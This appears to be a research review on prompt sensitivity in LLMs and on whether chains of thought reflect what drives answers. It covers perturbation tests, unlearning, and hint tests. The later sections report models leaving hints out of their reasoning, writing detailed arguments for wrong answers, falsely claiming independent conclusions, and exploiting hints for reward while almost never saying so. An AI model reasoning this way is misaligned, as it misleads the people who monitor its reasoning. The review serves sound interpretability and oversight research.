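*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* looks for instability that the answers don't show. It covers 50 open models and five templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each template, the researchers mask words in the question and options and compute interaction scores, which measure what a group of words contributes beyond its parts. If *I*ₛ and *I*′ₛ are the scores of a word group *S* under two templates, their measure averages

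$$\frac{|I_S - I'_S|}{(|I_S| + |I'_S|)/2}$$

over all groups with a substantial score under at least one template. The value is 0 when nothing changes and 2 whenever the score changes sign.

In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made the model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The score for "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, an instability of 0.03. The score for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, an instability of 2. Average instability ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the substantial interactions changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two.

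Models may be more stable than these numbers suggest. The measure counts a small interaction that changes sign as heavily as a large one, and it relies on prompts with many masked words, which no user would write. The researchers also find that interactions among many words are the least stable, which arithmetic could partly explain. An interaction among *k* words adds and subtracts the model's scores on 2ᵏ masked prompts. If each score shifts independently by a typical amount σ, the interaction shifts by about 2^(*k*/2) σ, which is 2σ for two words and 16σ for eight.

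In the largest of the three studies, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, then collected Qwen-plus's responses to all 132,000 versions. Grok 4 Fast graded the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score had a lower standard deviation across their eleven versions, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and take it to mean that quality and robustness have shared causes.

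A simpler explanation is that the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the same eleven grades. If all eleven responses score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 35 instead, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. A single bad response therefore produces the pattern by itself. The ceiling at 100 strengthens it, because grades with a very high average have little room to vary.

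The study also can't show how much harmless rewording matters. Some of the rewrites deliberately made the instruction vaguer or surrounded it with irrelevant material, so a worse response may be reasonable given the new prompt. The judge's instructions also required different scores for even subtle differences between responses. A judge that follows them will report instability among responses that most readers would consider equally good.

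None of these studies tests a frontier model from 2026 or compares a model's stability with and without long reasoning. The interaction measure uses the probability of the answer as the next token, so it would miss any correction made in a chain of thought. Easy benchmarks also limit how much instability a strong model can show. GPT-4.1 mini got about 96% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, so two typical templates could disagree about correctness on at most 8% of them. Researchers would need questions that a frontier model sometimes gets wrong to find out how stable it is.

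### Why prompts with the same meaning give different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the instability with calculus. A language model turns each prompt into internal vectors, one set per layer, and computes the next token's probabilities from them. Let Δ*h* be the difference between the vectors of two prompts at some layer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the network as a straight line near the first prompt, gives

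$$\Delta \log P(y) \approx \nabla_h \log P(y) \cdot \Delta h$$

The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log P(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log P(y)\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

Liu and Chu found that the right-hand side is not close to zero. If it were, two prompts with the same meaning would have to give nearly the same log-probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of Δ*h* grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset this growth. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas the middle layers of an image classifier pull pictures of the same class closer together.

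The output may not change even when the bound is large. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If Δ*h* is (3, 4), the log-probability changes by 2.5. A Δ*h* of (4, −3) has the same length and therefore the same bound of 2.5, but the change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The approximation is also least reliable when Δ*h* is large, which is the case the argument depends on.

The comparison with the image classifier is doubtful as well. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language models. Vectors in a Transformer usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between them can grow even if their directions become more similar.

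Liu and Chu report that within each series, models with a higher bound tend to have a higher PromptSensiScore. This is a correlation, and each series has only two or three models, none with more than 4 billion parameters.

They also ran the models on one prompt while replacing the internal vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt. They then compared the resulting log-probability with the second prompt's. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference without the replacement was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference fell in all eleven models.

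This is causal evidence that the effect of the wording passes through these vectors. But some reduction was inevitable, because the experiment copies part of one computation into the other and leaves fewer layers in which the two can diverge. The experiment doesn't show that the models are sensitive because they fail to group equivalent prompts together. A useful control would have been to replace the vector with one from an unrelated prompt, or to move it the same distance in a random direction.

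Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring also applies here. Some of Liu and Chu's templates end in "Answer:", while others stop right after the last option. Without "Answer:", a letter is a less likely next token, so the correct letter's log-probability can fall a long way even if the model's top-ranked option stays the same. This could explain why Liu and Chu found that the template accounts for more of the variation in the correct token's score than the question does. Measuring the difference between two options' scores, as contrastive attribution does, would cancel out any change that affects both scores equally.

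The interaction study describes the change in more detail but does not identify a separate cause. The interaction scores are defined to add up to the model's output, so when the output changes, some of them must change too. The study also links lower sensitivity to four features: instruction tuning, larger size, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in each computation. (A mixture of experts instead sends each token through only some parts of the network.) The evidence on worked examples is experimental, because the model stays the same when they are added. Comparing a model before and after tuning is also fairly strong evidence that the tuning made the difference. The comparisons of size and design are weaker evidence, because the models compared can differ in many other ways.

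Sadrieh's results suggest that finding one good wording won't solve the problem. On average, the accuracy spread on a whole dataset was 54% smaller than the average gap per question, so more than half of the instability depended on the particular pairing of template and question. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the figure was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

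### Making answers more stable

A user can ask the same question in several wordings and take the majority answer. Suppose 70% of reasonable wordings lead to B and 30% to C. Two people who each try one random wording get the same answer 58% of the time. If each takes the majority of five, B wins about 84% of the time, and the two agree about 73% of the time. Voting takes five times as many queries, and it makes the answer more stable whether or not B is correct. If only 40% of wordings lead to the correct answer, the majority of five is correct 32% of the time.

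Calibration takes fewer resources. One version replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A", checks which option the model still rates most likely, and corrects the model's probabilities for that bias. Sadrieh points out that such remedies leave the model unchanged, so the sensitivity returns when users stop applying them.

Worked examples in the prompt also help. In the interaction study, most of the improvement came from the first example. An example shows the model what form the answer should take, which may be why one is often enough. However, Alkaeed cites a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on one task, and examples reduced the effect only slightly.

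Xie and colleagues found that technical terms and explicit instructions, such as "compare and contrast", were more common in prompts with high and stable scores, so they built a program that rewrites prompts to add both. The table shows the judge's scores on four of their six tasks.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
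| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts made the scores steadier, but partly because the new prompts asked for something different. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for the QuickSort method, so the responses naturally vary less. This helps a user who wants QuickSort, but it doesn't make the model treat two equivalent prompts alike. Rewriting also made creative writing more uniform and worse.

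The obvious way to make the model itself more stable is to train it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh found that this raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation on individual questions, and suggests that the phrasings interfere with one another. During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter. At least two of the three phrasings pushed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, which is less than the 75% expected by chance. But averaging the gradients did reduce their strength by about a fifth.

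Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method combines the gradients differently:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with that sign.

If three phrasings produce the values 3, 2 and −1 for a parameter, ordinary averaging gives 1.33. Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and averages the other two, which gives 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes values at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

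Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The new methods nearly halved the variation on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy, in the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, where training could adjust all the parameters. The two 8-billion-parameter models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, did not show the same clear benefit. Two older methods, which reward a model for giving similar outputs or similar internal vectors across phrasings, worked less well because their effects didn't carry over to new tasks.

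The main score in these tests was Rouge-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. Sadrieh chose it because comparing the probabilities of fixed options can hide changes in what a model writes. But it also scores "Yes" and "Yes, it does" differently, so part of the improvement could come from models learning to phrase their answers more uniformly. Grading the same outputs with a judge would show how much.

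## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Rewording a prompt can change both a model's written reasoning and its answer, so researchers test whether the reasoning helped produce the answer by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the chain of thought. For example, if a model writes a paragraph about Hohokam maize and then answers B to the temple-mound question, they can delete the paragraph, replace it or add an error to it, and then ask for the answer again.

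### Four edits to a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that later studies have often reused.

| Edit | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain off after a sentence and asks for the answer | Same answer, so the model may have settled on it before writing the rest |
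| Adding mistakes | Puts an error in one sentence and lets the model continue from there | Same answer, so the model may be ignoring what it wrote |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model reword the beginning, then lets the original model continue | Lower accuracy, so the exact wording may carry information that readers can't see |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the whole chain with a row of "..." | Higher accuracy than with no chain, so extra computation may help whatever the text says |

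The last edit works because a Transformer computes a set of vectors for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers, even if the text is only dots.

On one of their questions, the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. In it, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

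Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For the first two edits, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original chain came before the cut or the mistake. The area over the curve (AOC) is 0 if the answer never changes and is larger the more the answer depends on the chain. The table shows six of the sets.

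| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

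The reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions, but on fewer than 10% of those in the three science sets. On the logic questions, it changed many answers without raising accuracy much, so it must have turned right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

The results of the other two edits were more favorable to the reasoning. Filler text didn't raise accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly lowered it, so neither extra computation nor hidden information in the wording seemed to explain why chains of thought helped.

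Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

These models are old, and they wrote only four sentences of reasoning on average. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) repeated the most extreme version of early answering, in which the model answers with no chain, on 100 grade-school maths problems. The answer changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. This suggests that even fairly recent models often need to write something down to solve simple word problems.

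But the measurement looks unreliable. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem and tested each one, Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89%. Sampling more chains should not change the average result for a single chain, so the rise probably comes from an error, perhaps in how the software extracted the answers.

### How much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning

The four edits show whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not how much of the professor's influence reaches the answer through it. Attribution graphs estimate this amount by multiplying scores along paths. Causal mediation analysis measures it by swapping the reasoning between two prompts.

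The researcher collects reasoning written for the plain question and for the question with the professor's hint, and then combines each prompt with each kind of reasoning. Suppose the probability of B comes out like this:

| | Plain reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| **Hinted prompt** | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Let *Y*(*x*, *r*) be the probability of B with prompt *x* and reasoning *r*, where 0 means plain and 1 means hinted. Then

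$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) = 0.65 - 0.20 = 0.45$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0) = 0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$$

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the reasoning. Here that is three quarters of the total.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also defines the indirect effect with the hinted prompt held fixed, as *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0). That gives 0.45 here too, but the two versions can differ. Suppose the probability rises to 0.80 with the hinted prompt, the hinted reasoning or both. The indirect effect is then 0.60 with the plain prompt and 0 with the hinted one. The two redundant hints caused the same problem, and here the reasoning acts as the second hint.

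*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this method to pairs of reasoning problems. It interprets a high indirect effect to mean that the model gives more weight to the reasoning steps than to the problem, and a high direct effect to mean the opposite.

Swapping can overstate the role of the reasoning. As Lanham and colleagues point out, most chains end with the answer, so a model that is shown the hinted chain may simply copy "the answer is B" from its last line. Removing that line first makes the test fairer. Swapping can also produce odd combinations, such as a chain that relies on the professor's opinion after a prompt that doesn't mention a professor.

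### Making a model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from the chain of thought doesn't delete the fact from the model. A model that knows the Mississippian culture built temple mounds can still use that knowledge after the sentence about it has gone. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the information from the model's weights. Their method, FUR, has four steps:

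1. Let the model write a chain of thought, and split it into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one of these sentences less probable, changing only a part of each layer that seems to store facts.
3. Check that the copy has forgotten the sentence but little else.
4. Ask the original and the copy for the answer without a chain of thought, and compare.

If *p* is the probability of the sentence before this training and *p*\* its probability afterwards, the forgetting is measured by

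$$E = \frac{p - p^*}{p}$$

For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, *E* averaged 43%. About 98% of answers to other questions in the set stayed the same, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9 to 63.8, so the damage elsewhere was small. Tutek and colleagues don't aim for an *E* of 100%, because a model that can no longer produce an ordinary sentence would probably write badly in general.

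A chain counts as faithful if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. Each step's score is the fall in the probability of the original answer when the model forgets that step. If forgetting the sentence about Mississippian mounds lowers the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.4, that sentence scores 0.3.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions and often changed the answer. The altered models also wrote new chains of thought that supported different answers, which suggests that the training had done more than suppress one sentence. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because the model may have ignored the fact all along, the training may have failed to remove it, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. FUR's rate of faithful chains is therefore a lower bound.

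Tutek and colleagues say FUR tests parametric faithfulness, whether the reasoning matches what the model has stored in its weights, while text edits test only contextual faithfulness, whether the answer follows the text. They consider parametric faithfulness a stronger guarantee. But in FUR's final comparison, both models answer without written reasoning, so the method can't show that writing the steps helped. FUR also suits facts better than calculations. John's five apples are in the prompt, so there is no stored fact about them to unlearn.

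### Removing one step at a time

FUR needs access to the weights. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty, in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), published a test that needs only text, and applied it to 16 models. They remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when the model sees the question and that one sentence. The overall score is

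$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one step is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28. The table gives some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for grade-school maths.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
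| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. In "genuine" reasoning, the chain raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of the steps are necessary. In "scaffolding", the chain raises accuracy but few steps are necessary. In "decoration", the chain doesn't raise accuracy and few steps are necessary. They conclude that most leading models produce decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes reasoning genuine.

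The second conclusion depends heavily on o4-mini, whose numbers are hard to believe. The sufficiency test shows the model the whole review along with one reasoning step. A model that guessed at random would match its original verdict half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Blank or unreadable responses would explain this, because software that finds no verdict would record a changed answer in both tests. DeepSeek-R1-32B's 44% on reviews is also below chance.

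Misread answers have already caused one such error in this study. A correction to the software that extracts answers raised Claude's measured accuracy on news topics from 27% to 86% and lowered its measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the visible response, and the model could generate new hidden reasoning each time they queried it.

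The low scores are more credible, but they don't show that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, because a chain of thought often repeats itself. If a model writes "5 − 2 = 3" and then "he has 3 left", deleting either sentence leaves the 3 in place. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with *k* separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1%, would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a film review, which is absurd. But their bound implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as the redundant hints showed.

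Their experiment with artificial questions is more informative. When a review contained a single clue, only 3% of Claude's steps were necessary. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the share rose to 35%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 8% to 28%. A low share of necessary steps is therefore partly due to easy questions, which the model can answer directly from the prompt.

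### The same questions in eight languages

A model's knowledge also affects how much its answer depends on its written reasoning. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (October 2026), Resck, Sun and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. They adapted Lanham and colleagues' four edits and measured how much the log-probability of the original answer fell, as in leave-one-out. To add a mistake, they had another model replace one word with its opposite.

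On questions that mainly require knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, the mistake moved 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. An answer counts as moved even if its probability only falls from 0.99 to 0.98, but outright changes follow the same pattern. Among the knowledge questions that a model could handle in both languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba in 80 cases and only in English in 9. For mathematics and logic, the counts were 73 and 40.

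Resck and colleagues explain this with their reliance hypothesis. A model that can recall the answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, but it can recall less in languages with little training text. Mathematics has to be worked out in any language, so the choice of language makes less difference for mathematical questions.

The models' confidence fits this account only partly. Answers depended much more on the written reasoning in languages where the models were less confident; on the knowledge questions, the correlation between confidence and dependence was −0.97. Within a single language, the correlation was −0.01, so an uncertain answer was no more likely to depend on the reasoning than a confident one. Low confidence is therefore not a good sign that a particular answer depends on its chain of thought.

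The models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the usable ones may not be typical. Yoruba and Swahili also account for most of the range in the amount of training text. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank in the strictest checks and was no longer statistically significant in some of them. It was most robust with filler, which doesn't require a second model to write the edits.

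### Needing the reasoning and reporting it

All these tests measure dependence, which is different from faithfulness because a model may write down its true reasoning and still be able to answer without it. Suppose a model is asked about John's apples and writes that 5 − 2 = 3. If its network can do the same subtraction without writing anything, the answer will still be 3 after someone deletes the chain. Early answering will then classify the reasoning as post-hoc, even though it correctly describes how the model got the answer.

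Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, which weakens their conclusion about model size. Larger models can do more sums in a single step, so they need written steps less often, but this doesn't make the steps they write less accurate descriptions of how they reach their answers.

Dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to write a paragraph about Hohokam maize, and that paragraph leads it to answer B. Deleting the paragraph may well change the answer, even though the paragraph doesn't mention the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) discusses hints that affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it.

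The mistake test also can't distinguish a model that corrects the wrong number from one that never used it, because both keep their original answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next. A model that corrects the mistake may need its reasoning without being constrained by errors in it.

Tests of necessity are still useful for people who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If a task is too hard for the model to do without written reasoning, the important steps probably have to appear somewhere in the text.

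### When an edit disturbs more than the content

A changed answer can also overstate how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that decide whether to join a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change their behaviour. Partial reasoning had only a modest effect compared with neutral filler. The filler can also be a problem, because a long row of dots is unlike normal text, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain with a single "...".

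Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing a model's written reasoning with changing its internal activations. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles that required it to follow a chain of invented facts and write down each link. They then either replaced one link in the text or left the text alone and replaced the activations at that link with activations from a run where the link was different. In both cases, they knew in advance what the new answer should be. The model gave that answer after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of activation changes.

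Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning. This may be right, but some of the gap between text edits and activation edits may come from failures of the activation method. In their control, they overwrote the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, which should have changed the answer nearly every time but did so in only 83% of cases.

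### How strong the edit was

An edit can also be too weak to change anything. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate edits on a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning.
- **1:** the change might affect the reasoning but doesn't remove support for the answer.
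- **2:** support for the answer is clearly weaker, gone or reversed, but doesn't move to another option.
- **3:** support clearly moves to another option.

A person rated 96 edited chains and 96 edited questions, and the researchers compared three automatic measures with these ratings. An LLM judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.89 for both kinds of edit. Cosine distance between embeddings correlated at −0.06 for chains and −0.10 for questions, so it was useless for this purpose. An edit can change the meaning a lot without affecting the argument, such as calling bacon a vegetable when the argument never depends on what bacon is.

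Le and colleagues had the judge rate the edited chains that Tutek and colleagues had used for comparison with FUR. In every dataset, more than half were weak (strength 0 or 1), and for most models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. One edit changed "Snow is cold, and it can be slippery" to "Snow is warm, and it can be very sticky", but the next sentence still said that sandals in snow make your feet cold and wet.

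To take strength into account, Le and colleagues calculate the flip rate separately for each level *s*:

$$FR(s) = \frac{\text{edits of strength } s \text{ that change the answer}}{\text{all edits of strength } s}$$

A model that uses its reasoning sensibly should have a high FR(3) and an FR(0) near zero. FR(0) was tiny for all four models when the reasoning was edited, but often above 20% when the question was edited, which is the same instability that studies of prompt wording find. Strong edits to the question also usually changed more answers than strong edits to the reasoning, though there were exceptions, especially Llama 3.2 3B on sports questions. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, strong question edits changed 84% of answers and strong reasoning edits changed 29%. The figures for strong reasoning edits are based on few cases.

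The difference is unsurprising because a model can still see the original question and the other steps when one step is altered, but it can't see the original question when the question itself is altered. Le and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only under the same kind of edit, and the 84% and 29% figures don't show that Llama ignores its reasoning.

Weak edits make earlier findings that answers depend little on the written reasoning less convincing. Suppose that of 100 inserted mistakes, 60 are weak, 32 are moderate and 8 are strong. A model that followed its reasoning perfectly might change its answer only for the 8 strong mistakes and some of the moderate ones. A researcher who expected 100 changes would wrongly conclude that the model ignored its reasoning.

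The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted may have had this problem too, though nobody has rated them on this scale. Part of the difference between algebra and science could come from the edits, since a wrong number in an algebra problem usually changes the result, while a wrong detail in an argument about light and sound may not matter. The edits can't explain the whole difference, because early answering inserts no mistakes and ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order.

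## Whether the written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A chain of thought can help produce an answer without mentioning a hint that influenced that answer. Researchers use the hint test to look for such omissions.

### The hint test

In its usual form, the test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Choose one of the other options, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
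3. Keep the case only if the new answer is the hinted option.
4. Have an LLM judge or a keyword search decide whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate, which many papers call the faithfulness rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{kept cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all kept cases}}$$

If the professor's hint changes 30 of 100 answers to the option he names, and the chain of thought mentions him in 12 of those 30 cases, the rate is 40%.

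Step 3 excludes cases where the hint had no visible effect, because a chain that leaves out such a hint may have left out nothing important. It also excludes cases where the hint made an option more probable without changing the answer, so the test can't detect when a chain leaves out these weaker influences.

Some of the kept cases can still be noise. Suppose the model changes its answer to 15 of the 100 questions when it gets the same prompt twice, and the new answers are spread evenly over the three other options. About 5 of them will match the hint by chance. A model that acknowledged the professor whenever his hint changed its answer would then score only 25 out of the 30 kept cases, or 83%.

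### The first results

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's worked examples. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

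In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions are unlikely to be due to lack of space. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates a little, but the gains levelled off. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

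Reasoning models still mentioned hints more often than their predecessors. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers, running them on 498 exam questions in February and March 2026. Every hint for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. The table shows the five hints that add text to the prompt, with acknowledgement rates from two ways of classifying the same chains of thought.

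| Hint | What the prompt claims about the option | Kept cases | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags beside the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
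| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude as the judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. But the study included only one model from most of the nine families, so it can't separate the effect of a family from the peculiarities of that model.

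The low rate for consistency hints may partly reflect noise. A sixth hint only reordered the options so that the target came first. It moved answers to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If chance and general instability moved answers to the target that often under every hint, they would account for about 186 of the 650 consistency cases. Excluding those would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to as much as 50%. Young ran the models at temperature zero, which reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it.

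DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the 39% that Chen's group reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judges may have applied different standards, so the higher score is not evidence of progress.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and gives an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The second runs the same search but sends chains without a match to a panel of three language models, which raises the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reads every chain and gives a rate of 69.7%.

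The 74.4% figure is doubtful, because the paper's pattern-search rates for the five hint types imply an overall rate of about 82%. The other two figures are consistent with their breakdowns, and they differ enough to change conclusions about models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models with the combined classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

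Most of the disagreement between the combined classifier and Claude concerns the sycophancy hint, in which a professor suggests an answer. In 883 of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, the combined classifier found an acknowledgement and Claude did not. The reverse happened twice. In a typical disputed chain, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the chain mentions the professor. Claude was told to look for dependence, meaning that the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer, and this chain presents the professor's opinion as matching a conclusion the model reached independently.

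Young considers both readings defensible. A mention is enough to let a reader know that the prompt contained a hint and check whether it mattered. But the stricter reading is better for judging what produced the answer. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The looser reading would still count that reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor.

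Claude isn't always stricter, though. It counted a remark that option D fit "the expected format" as an acknowledgement of the metadata hint, which seems lenient. The study has no human labels to settle such cases. The classifiers can also only assess what the chain says about the hint, not whether the model relied on it.

### The reasoning text and the final answer

Many users never read the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, using nearly the same cases plus those with reordered options.

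| Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
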